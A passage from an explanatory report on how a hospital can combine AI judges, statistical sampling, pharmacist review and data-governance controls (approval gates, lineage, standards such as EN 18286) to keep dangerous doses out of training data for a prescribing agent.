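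A small number of expert scores can improve a judge considerably. Fine-tuning a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, on between two and 46 cases per task raised its agreement with physicians on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points, and brought it to the physicians' own level on three. On the landmark cases, training on 93 scored answers from two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting examples in the model's instructions instead of fine-tuning it gave inconsistent results. The fine-tuned judge runs on a single large graphics processor, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records elsewhere.

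AI judges are most reliable when the question is narrow. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 did small tasks such as finding a diagnosis's position in a list. When an experienced clinician checked the results, at least 95% of the model's positive findings were right, and it had found at least 96% of what it should have. The hospital could split its own review into similarly small tasks. An AI judge could extract the drug, dose, age, weight and blood results from each trajectory, and ordinary software could then do the arithmetic.

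Broad questions are riskier. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that a medical judge without suitable instructions will treat legitimate clinical inferences as made-up facts. If an agent correctly calculated a creatinine clearance of 38, its trajectory would contain a number that isn't in the patient's record. A crude judge might reject that trajectory for this reason and keep the one that copied the eGFR. Such rejections would remove the examples the agent most needed, although automated rejection is often seen as the safe half of screening because synthetic examples are easy to replace.

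### Sending uncertain items to experts

The simplest way for a developer to save expert time is to have several AI judges label every item and send experts the ones on which the judges disagree. The experts also check a random sample of the rest.

*AgentDoG* used four models from different developers to judge each of the 500 trajectories in its test set. The models all agreed on 273 and split on 227. Two experts independently read every split case, and a third settled any disagreement. People also checked a random 20% of the unanimous cases, about 55, and confirmed the label every time.

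If one person did each spot check, this took about 509 expert readings before adjudication, roughly half the 1,000 needed for two experts to read everything. The hardest cases still got a full review.

Screening by disagreement can miss mistakes that all four models make. Finding no errors in a check of 55 of the 273 unanimous labels doesn't rule out about a dozen wrong ones in that group. For the prescription agent, the hospital should send every high-risk drug to a pharmacist even when the judges agree, and use disagreement to choose which ordinary prescriptions to send as well.

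### Probably approximately correct labelling

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, turned this kind of routing into a method with a mathematical guarantee. It works like this:

1. An AI model labels all n items and attaches an uncertainty score to each label.
2. The developer chooses ε, the largest acceptable share of wrong labels, and α, the acceptable chance of exceeding it.
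3. Experts label a random sample.
4. For every possible cut-off in the uncertainty score, the developer uses the sample to calculate an upper confidence limit on the share of the whole dataset that falls below the cut-off and has a wrong AI label.
5. The developer raises the cut-off until this limit exceeds ε. Experts label everything at or above that point, and the AI labels stand for the rest.

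The guarantee is that

number of wrong labels ÷ n ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof works because raising the cut-off can only add wrong AI labels. This means there is a single cut-off at which the true share of wrong labels first exceeds ε. The method can fail only if the confidence limit at that cut-off is too low, which happens with probability at most α, so the developer can try thousands of cut-offs without weakening the guarantee.

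Suppose the hospital applied this to the 6,500 trajectories in its second tier, where each label is "approve" or "reject", with ε at 1% and α at 5%. Pharmacists label a random 500. One wrong AI label in 500 gives an upper limit of about 0.95% on the error rate, but two give about 1.25%, which exceeds the 1% allowed. The hospital therefore sets the uncertainty cut-off at the second wrong label, counting from the least uncertain. If 80% of the trajectories fall below the cut-off, pharmacists label the other 1,300. Allowing for overlap with the sample, they read about 1,700 trajectories in total, which costs $85,000 instead of $325,000 for all 6,500. The hospital can then be 95% confident that no more than 65 labels are wrong. Unlike acceptance sampling, this method also identifies which items the experts should label.

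The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the AI model is. If the model's uncertainty scores are poor, experts have to label more of the data, but the error limit still holds. The guarantee does require a random sample and a valid way of calculating the confidence limit. It also treats the experts' labels as the truth, so the method will reproduce any misconception the pharmacists share.

The choice of confidence limit matters when errors are rare. Candès and colleagues allow a common approximation for large samples, the average error plus a margin based on how much the errors vary. If the sample contains no errors, both parts are zero and so is the limit. A developer could then accept every AI label after a small, lucky sample. They also suggest methods that are valid at any sample size, and a hospital should use one of those.

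A larger problem for high-risk data is that the guarantee covers only the dataset as a whole, so all 65 permitted errors could concern the same drug. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes it as a "dataset-level accuracy guarantee". Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's labels are always confident but wrong for one group and always correct but uncertain for another. Experts then spend nearly all their effort on the second group, which doesn't need it. They suggest using a small expert sample to correct the uncertainty scores for each group, but this would help the older, lighter patients only if someone had already defined them as a group.

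The method saves much less reading when it is applied separately to the most dangerous data with a much stricter error limit. In the hospital's first tier of 1,500 trajectories, a limit of 0.1% allows one wrong label. If there were two, pharmacists would have to read a random sample of about 1,165 to be 95% sure of finding at least one of them, so they might as well read all 1,500.

### Prediction-powered inference

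Sometimes a developer only needs to know how many items are defective, for example to decide whether a batch passes a gate. An AI judge can estimate this from the whole dataset, but its estimate will be wrong if it is too strict or too lenient. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, uses a small expert sample to correct the estimate:

corrected rate = AI judge's rate for all items + average of (expert verdict − AI verdict) in the sample

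where a verdict is 1 for a defective item and 0 for a sound one.

Suppose an AI judge calls 3% of the 10,000 trajectories defective. Pharmacists read a random 500, of which the judge had flagged 13. They find 18 defects, including seven the judge missed, and clear two that it had flagged. The judge's rate in the sample was one percentage point too low (2.6% instead of 3.6%), so adding one point to its 3% gives a corrected estimate of 4% for the whole dataset.

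The pharmacists' sample alone would have given an estimate of 3.6%, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The corrected estimate has a margin of about 1.1 points, because the pharmacists only have to measure the judge's mistakes, not the full defect rate. Without the judge, the hospital would need to read more than 900 trajectories to get the same precision. At $50 per trajectory, avoiding the extra reviews saves about $21,000.

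*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) both cite the method. For training data, though, it has two important limits. It estimates how many items are bad but doesn't identify them, so somebody still has to find and remove them. It also needs the sample to include some of the judge's mistakes. If the judge had missed ten dangerous doses among the 10,000, a random sample of 500 would contain none of them about 60% of the time. The correction for those doses would then be zero, and the estimate would look more precise than it was.

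### Reusing an expert's rubric

In reinforcement learning, an agent may make dozens of attempts at each task, too many for people to score. Experts can instead write a rubric for an AI judge to apply to every attempt. They score a small set of trial attempts themselves, then adjust the judge or the rubric's wording until the judge's scores match theirs. During training, they periodically check new attempts.

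The potential saving is larger than for any other method here. Suppose a pharmacist spends 40 hours writing the rubric ($6,000), and pharmacists score 100 trial attempts ($5,000). If the agent makes 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, the $11,000 of expert time comes to about 17 cents per attempt. Having a pharmacist score all 64,000 attempts would cost $3.2 million. The hospital would also have to pay for the judge's computing and the later checks, but the saving would still be very large.

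Reusing a rubric also repeats any fault in it. Buckley and colleagues found signs of faults in rubrics that physicians had used in published studies. They gave GPT-5 only the first few words of each case and scored its answers with their fine-tuned judge. On four of five questions about managing patients, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available marks after seeing 50 tokens or fewer, and on three of those it needed ten or fewer. The researchers suspect that the questions gave away key details and that the rubrics rewarded good guesses.

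A prescribing agent trained on such a rubric could learn to write a plausible answer before reading the patient's record. The hospital can easily test for this by hiding the blood results on some trial tasks and seeing whether the agent's score falls. If it still gets high marks for a rivaroxaban prescription, the rubric isn't testing whether the agent checks kidney function.

### Screening the 10,000 prescriptions

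Suppose 100 of the hospital's 10,000 trajectories contain a dangerous dose. A screener made up of rules and AI judges flags 1,000 trajectories, including 90 of those 100. Pharmacists read everything it flagged, plus a random 300 of the 9,000 it passed. At $50 a review, the 1,300 reviews cost $65,000, compared with $500,000 for reading the whole dataset once.

Even with a screener this good, only 9% of the flagged trajectories are dangerous, and the rest are false alarms. But that is nine times the rate in the whole dataset, so pharmacists who review flagged trajectories will find about nine times as many dangerous ones as they would in a random sample of the same size.

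The ten dangerous trajectories that the screener missed are among the other 9,000. The sample covers one in 30 of them, so the chance that it contains at least one of the ten is

1 − (29 ÷ 30)¹⁰ ≈ 29%.

About 71% of the time, then, the pharmacists would find nothing wrong in the sample and all ten would go into training. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need a sample of about 2,330, which would bring the total cost to about $166,000.

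A clean sample is also weak evidence of the screener's accuracy, because it is consistent with up to nearly 90 missed defects among the 9,000. From this sample, the hospital could not tell whether the screener had caught 90% of the dangerous doses, which was the true figure, or only about half. Planted errors can help, as they do with human reviewers, but they test only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

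Experts miss things too, so the gap between automated screening and full expert review is smaller than it first looks. The table shows how many dangerous trajectories would remain under each plan, excluding any found in the sample of 300. The third plan includes adjudicating 200 disagreements, and its figure is based on the assumption that the pharmacists' misses are unrelated to one another.

| Plan | Reviews | Cost | Left if pharmacists catch every defect they read | Left if each pharmacist catches 80% |
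|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every trajectory, one review | 10,000 | $500,000 | 0 | 20 |
| Screening, then one review of flagged items | 1,300 | $65,000 | 10 | 28 |
| Screening, then two reviews of flagged items | 2,500 | $125,000 | 10 | About 14 |

With realistic reviewers, screening followed by two careful reviews leaves fewer dangerous doses than one review of everything, at a quarter of the cost. This is the best argument for automated screening in high-risk work. It depends on the screener catching 90% of defects, and the hospital is less sure of that figure than of any other.

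It also matters which ten are left, because ten examples of the same mistake with the same drug could be most of what the agent learns about that drug. The hospital can reduce this risk by combining the screener with its three tiers. Pharmacists would read all 1,500 high-risk trajectories, whether or not the screener flagged them. If 400 of the flags fell in the other two tiers, pharmacists would also read those 400 and the random 300 from the unflagged trajectories in those tiers. The 2,200 reviews would cost $110,000, slightly more than the three-tier plan without AI judges.

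### Do strong models still need expert reviewers?

The case for replacing experts is stronger than it was a year ago. AI judges matched the level of agreement between physicians on three of five clinical tasks, and the models in that study are no longer the best available. After fine-tuning, a judge reproduced the main findings of five published medical studies without new human grading. The physicians in Buckley and colleagues' study disagreed with one another on 5% to 33% of answers, depending on the task. Software can also apply the same dosing rule consistently across ten thousand trajectories, while pharmacists get tired. For ordinary prescriptions, a hospital would probably waste money by having a person read everything.

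The evidence that automated screening works is much weaker for the mistakes that matter most. Studies of AI judges mainly measure average agreement on common kinds of answer. If 1% of trajectories are dangerous, a judge that approves everything is right 99% of the time. A judge that matches physicians on average could still miss nearly every dose based on the wrong measure of kidney function. Fine-tuning a judge on physicians' scores teaches it their leniency and blind spots. Neither human nor AI reviewers can see a trait hidden in harmless-looking data.

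It therefore makes sense to give software more freedom to flag data than to approve them. For the first tier, a pharmacist should keep the final decision until the hospital has tested the judge on dangerous doses. To be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than about 1% of them, the hospital would need 299 realistic examples, and the judge would have to catch every one. The examples would also have to cover many different drugs and mistakes, because 299 copies of the eGFR error would test the judge only on that error.

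## How does a review requirement fit into data governance?

Data governance defines who has authority over data and what evidence they must keep of their decisions. A review requirement becomes enforceable when a named person can block training and the training software rejects any data that person hasn't approved. International and European standards describe the necessary roles and records, but they let each organisation decide how much of its data people should read.

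### Who can say no?

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2025), Part 5 of the 5259 series, defines governance as a "human-based system comprising directing, overseeing and accountability". An organisation's board sets the strategy for data quality and is accountable for it. Managers monitor quality and answer to the board, and a data steward makes sure everyday work follows the organisation's policies.

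The standard also warns that responsibility can become unclear when many outside parties supply the data. That could easily happen with the prescription agent, because suppliers generate trajectories, a developer trains the agent and the hospital uses it. If a patient received the wrong dose, each could blame the others. Before any data arrive, the contracts should name the person who will approve the data.

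That person should not also be responsible for meeting the delivery date. A project manager whose bonus depends on a March launch has a reason to accept doubtful trajectories in February. The EU's code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models requires companies to assign separate responsibilities for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Companies must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

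The code doesn't apply to a hospital's prescribing data, but the hospital could divide the work similarly. The developer's project leader would be responsible for the risk, and the hospital's medication safety officer, a senior pharmacist outside the project, would approve or reject the data. A small company where everyone depends on the launch could pay an outside pharmacist to make the decision.

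### From delivery to retirement

The table follows the 10,000 prescription trajectories through their working life.

| Step | Who decides | Record | What blocks progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Data steward | Supplier, generating model and version, permission to use the data | Unknown source or missing permission |
| Risk tiering | Lead pharmacist | Tier of each trajectory and the reason for it | A trajectory without a tier |
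| Review | Pharmacists and an adjudicator | Each verdict, the reason, the time spent and the guidance used | An unresolved disagreement, or reviewers who miss too many planted errors |
| Release | Medication safety officer | Approved version, permitted use, known limits and expiry date | An unread first-tier trajectory, or a dangerous dose in the second-tier sample |
| Training | Training software, under rules the developer's engineers can't change | Data, code, starting model and finished model | Data that don't match the approved version |
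| Monitoring | Pharmacists who use the agent | Corrected drafts, incidents and the agent's version | A dangerous draft, which suspends the agent for that drug |
| Correction | Medication safety officer | Affected trajectories, models and patients | Failed tests on the kind of patient affected |
| Retirement | Data steward | What the hospital deleted, what it kept and why | An open investigation or a legal duty to keep records |

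At each step, someone has to act before the data can move on. If the pharmacists run out of time, the trajectories stay where they are. Under a weaker system, in which data move on unless someone objects, trajectories the pharmacists had no time to review would move on as if they had been approved.

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists find the rivaroxaban mistake in the first version of the dataset. A programmer writes a rule that finds all 100 trajectories with the same fault, and the developer corrects them to make version 2. Two pharmacists then read every first-tier trajectory and have another 62 corrected, which makes version 3. The invented record for its release might look like this:

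| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Repeat prescriptions, version 3; 10,000 trajectories from two sources |
| Permitted use | Imitation training of the prescribing agent for adult patients |
| Changes since version 1 | 100 trajectories corrected for using eGFR as creatinine clearance; 62 corrected for other faults |
| Guidance | Hospital anticoagulant policy, version 7, September 2026 |
| First tier | All 1,500 read separately by two pharmacists; 287 disagreements adjudicated; corrected items read again |
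| Second tier | Software checked all 6,500; pharmacists read 299 from each source and found no dangerous dose |
| Third tier | Software checked all 2,000; no routine human review |
| Reviewers | Six pharmacists, with registration numbers; none worked for the suppliers |
| Planted errors | A single reader caught 80 of 100; all 100 removed before release |
| Known limits | About 30 faulty second-tier trajectories per source can't be ruled out; no dialysis patients |
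| Decision | Approved by Ruth Adeyemi, medication safety officer, 9 November 2026 |
| Expiry | 9 May 2027, or earlier if the anticoagulant policy or the laboratory's kidney tests change |

The entries for guidance and limits are the most likely to matter later. When the hospital changes its anticoagulant policy, the steward can find every dataset that pharmacists checked against the old policy. If the developer wants to reuse the trajectories for a kidney clinic, the record shows that nobody has approved them for patients on dialysis.

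### How software enforces the gate

People break written rules when they are in a hurry, so the training system should apply the rule itself. One way is to tie each approval to an exact copy of the data:

1. Software calculates a cryptographic hash of the dataset, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing one character anywhere in the data produces a different code.
2. The medication safety officer digitally signs the hash. The system stores the signature in a register that the developer's engineers can read but not edit.
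3. When an engineer starts a training job, the software calculates the hash again and looks for a valid approval that hasn't expired. If there is none, the job doesn't start.
4. When training ends, the software adds the hashes of the data, the code and the starting model to the new model's record.

Changing a single dose from 20 mg to 15 mg therefore voids the approval of the whole dataset. If people had to reread everything after each correction, they would soon stop making corrections. The system can avoid this by also giving each trajectory its own hash. The 9,999 unchanged trajectories then keep their verdicts, a pharmacist reads the changed one, and the officer signs the new version. Someone should also review the dataset as a whole, because an engineer could include one approved trajectory 50 times without changing its text.

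The approval has to cover the data in the form the model will learn from. Training software often cuts long trajectories to a fixed length. If this removed the final referral to a pharmacist, the agent could learn to read an alarming blood result and do nothing. The developer should therefore cut and format the trajectories before calculating the hash. For reinforcement learning, the officer would sign the tasks, environment, grader and rubric instead.

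Developers sometimes have a good reason to train a model before the review is finished, for example to find out whether the software works. An exception should name the dataset version, the purpose, the person who allowed it and an end date. The end date has to apply to the model too, because the model will still have learned from unapproved data when the exception ends. After that date, the developer either deletes the model or completes the review before anyone uses it.

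An engineer could also bypass the gate by copying the data to a rented computer and training there. The hospital can guard against this by refusing to install any agent whose record doesn't list approved data. A dishonest developer could still forge the record, but the gate means that avoiding review would require fraud rather than just skipping a step.

### Logs from real patients

After a few months of use, the agent's logs would be the most realistic training data the hospital has. Each log contains a real request, the agent's draft and whatever the pharmacist changed. It also records the patient's illnesses and medicines, which the patient disclosed to get treatment, not to improve a company's product.

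*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) quotes the Act's requirement that a provider's data practices cover the original purpose for which personal data were collected. Recording that purpose doesn't authorize a new one. Under European data protection law, the new use needs its own legal basis, and health data need an additional justification. The data steward should settle this at intake, before reviewers open the logs, because reviewing them is itself a use of the data.

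Careful review makes the privacy problem worse, because the reviewers most likely to find a wrong dose are those who see the most of the patient's record. Removing names and addresses helps and doesn't hinder the review, but blurring other details can make the review impossible. For example, a woman who weighs 65 kg and has a creatinine of 85 µmol/L would have a creatinine clearance of about 52 ml/min at age 75 and 49 at age 79, and the threshold for changing the rivaroxaban dose lies between those values. If the log gave her age only as "75 to 79", a pharmacist couldn't tell which dose was right.

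The hospital therefore has to protect many of these details by controlling who sees them. The original 2024 text of Article 10, which Davenport also quotes, is a useful model. It allowed providers to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias when this was strictly necessary, but gave them no general right to train on medical records. Providers had to document access, limit it to authorised people with a duty of confidentiality, not pass the data to others, and delete it afterwards. Davenport, who leads the European working group on data standards, said the group was not writing a standard for this permission, partly because members didn't know how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

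For the prescription logs, the hospital could use its own pharmacists, who already handle such records, and send only synthetic trajectories to outside reviewers. Each pharmacist would see only the logs assigned to them, on a hospital computer that records what they open and prevents copying. This takes more of the pharmacists' time, but it avoids giving thousands of patient records to freelancers the hospital has never met.

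### What should a buyer ask for?

A supplier's assurance that "experts reviewed the data" is weak evidence that they did. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, had kept project documents for customers including Google and Meta in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The same month, the magazine Inc. reported that a Scale project meant to give Google access to highly qualified contributors had attracted people who submitted gibberish, wrong information and AI-generated text. Scale disputed Inc.'s account and said it removed such work before delivery. A customer with only a promise of expert work would have struggled to check either account.

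The contract can require better proof:

- the professional registration of each reviewer, confirmed by an independent auditor if the supplier won't disclose names;
- the number of reviews of each trajectory, the time each took and the original verdicts;
- the share of planted errors that reviewers caught;
- any AI tools the reviewers used, and any subcontractors;
- the customer's right to review a sample again and reject the batch;
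- a duty to report faults that the supplier discovers after delivery.

The right to review a sample is the most valuable, because it doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty. Suppose a supplier claims that no more than 0.5% of its trajectories contain a dangerous dose. The hospital's pharmacists read 299 trajectories chosen at random and find five with dangerous doses. If the claim were true, they would find five or more only about 2% of the time, so the hospital would have good grounds to reject the batch or ask how the supplier did its review.

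CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October draft of a European standard on quality management for the AI Act, supports such demands. It covers purchased training data and annotation services. Under the draft, a provider must set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance and keep records of how it verified what they delivered. It may outsource the work but remains responsible for compliance. However, the draft only recommends that the provider tell suppliers what qualifications their staff need, so a hospital that wants registered pharmacists has to put that in the contract.

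### When someone finds a defect after training

Suppose the pharmacists had missed the eGFR mistake, and a colleague noticed it in the agent's drafts three months after launch. The hospital can stop the agent from drafting anticoagulant prescriptions the same day. Its options after that depend on its data lineage, the record of where data came from, how they were changed and which models were trained on them.

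Lineage lets the developer trace the wrong draft back to the agent's version, the dataset and the 100 faulty trajectories, and then find everything else those trajectories affected. For example, the developer may also have used them to train an agent for hospital discharges, which then generated 2,000 new examples for training a third agent. Without lineage, the developer would have to suspend all its agents or guess which ones were safe. The hospital also needs to know which version drafted each prescription, so that pharmacists can recheck the patients who received the wrong dose.

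If an earlier version of the agent predates the faulty data, the hospital can go back to it immediately, though it may lack newer abilities. The developer can also repair the agent by correcting the trajectories and retraining from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on them. The computing would be cheap, at the earlier estimate of $2,000 for one pass through the dataset, and testing and approval would cause most of the delay. If the agent had gone through reinforcement learning after imitation, the developer would have to repeat that stage too.

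Training the existing agent further on correct doses is quicker but, as with the misaligned models, could leave some bad behaviour behind. The developer should therefore test the repaired agent on many cases of older, lighter patients before the hospital trusts it with anticoagulants again. If the fault came from a base model that another company trained, neither the hospital nor the developer can remove it at the source. They can only train the model further, restrict what the agent does or switch to another model.

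The 2025 draft of EN 18286 requires a provider to be able to trace each version of its system to the businesses it supplied, but only recommends linking the version to datasets. The provider must also tell the relevant parties when it corrects, disables or recalls a faulty system. A developer that met only the mandatory requirements could recall the prescribing agent from every hospital without knowing that its discharge agent had learned the same mistake.

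Retiring a dataset can destroy this ability. The draft requires providers to plan how they will destroy or archive unused data when they retire a system, as long as destruction doesn't prevent them from complying with the law. For patient logs, privacy is a reason to delete them. The hospital could keep the review record and the hashes, which would still show which data each model was trained on, but it could no longer search the deleted logs for a newly discovered fault. Synthetic trajectories raise fewer privacy concerns, so the hospital can keep them as long as any agent trained on them is in use.

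### What the standards add

| Standard | Status in December 2026 | Use for a review gate |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259-3 | Published in 2024 | Requirements for managing and improving data quality |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Published in 2024 | Process for preparing and labelling data, including who does what and how they check and revise labels |
| ISO/IEC 5259-5 | Published in 2025 | Duties of the board and managers |
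| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | General management system for AI, which outside auditors can certify |
| EN 18286:2026 | Published, and harmonised under the EU AI Act since October 2026 | Quality management for providers of high-risk AI |
| prEN 18284 | Draft | Quality and governance of datasets, including annotations |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary US framework, published in 2023 | Method for governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks |

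The process standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), is the most practical international document for organising a review. Its scope includes reinforcement learning, and it has separate clauses on assigning labelling tasks, checking the results and revising them. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2025) is the companion standard on management requirements, released for European comment. In November 2026, Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026) reported that European bodies had adopted the process standard, whose development Chinese experts led, as a reference for assessing AI compliance in more than 30 countries.

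A standard adopted in Europe needs a further step before it carries legal weight under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether the standard reflects the law and, if it does, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that providers who follow the standard meet the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

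EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed its first vote in January and drew 1,288 comments. The European standards bodies adopted a final version on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard mainly supports Article 17, on quality management, while the duty to keep errors out of data comes from Article 10. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect on training data when it says that the standard "changes everything".

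The standard meant for Article 10 is prEN 18284. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)* describes its aim as setting requirements for datasets and ways to measure qualities such as correctness and completeness. A June 2025 outline that Davenport presented has a chapter on annotations, including poisoned and biased ones, and later chapters on the release, maintenance and retirement of datasets. The drafters hoped to send the Commission a draft by mid-June 2026, before public comment. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the standard as under development.

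CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI Act standards skip the formal vote if public consultation goes well. Skipping the vote could shorten the final stage, which makes it more likely that providers will have the standard before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. But comments from the consultation would then be addressed only in the next version, so a weak rule on annotations could remain in the first edition.

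ISO/IEC 42001 has no such status and isn't meant to get it. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office found it not fully aligned with the Act. A certificate can still reassure a customer that a supplier manages AI systematically. The NIST framework isn't binding either, but its 2024 profile for generative AI is useful when writing contracts because it treats poorly vetted suppliers and untraceable data as separate risks.

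The data control provisions in these standards leave the amount of human review to the organisation. ISO/IEC 5259-5 advises boards to set controls according to their appetite for risk, their objectives and the law. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 requires procedures for labelling and filtering data "as appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A hospital could have complete paperwork whether two pharmacists read every anticoagulant trajectory or one pharmacist read only 50.

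### Can good records hide bad data?

Critics say this kind of governance rewards paperwork, and the standards partly support that criticism. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements and notes that this differs from the usual meaning, which includes what customers expect. A provider could keep a complete and accurate record of every step of a review in which both pharmacists compared eGFR with the wrong threshold and left the dose too high.

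Review records are better evidence of quality when they include results that could have come out badly. A record that two pharmacists approved a dataset could describe a careful review or a careless one. A record that a single reader caught 80 of 100 planted errors is more informative, because a careless reader would probably have caught fewer. Review times can also reveal problems, since a pharmacist who approved 60 trajectories in an hour can't have checked each patient's kidney function properly. An auditor should therefore ask for these figures and have another pharmacist reread some of the approved trajectories without seeing the earlier verdicts.

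A supplier that knows which errors the hospital plants can game even these measures by training its reviewers to find those errors and little else. The hospital should choose the planted errors itself, change them often and compare the results with the mistakes that turn up once the agent is in use. If reviewers catch 95% of planted errors but ward pharmacists keep correcting the same kind of dosing mistake by the agent, the planted errors are too easy to find.

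Record-keeping also takes time away from reading trajectories. Software can record hashes, times and verdicts automatically, so pharmacists should only have to write down what it can't capture, such as why they rejected a dose. A short note like "eGFR used instead of creatinine clearance" takes seconds to type and is enough to start a search for the same fault.
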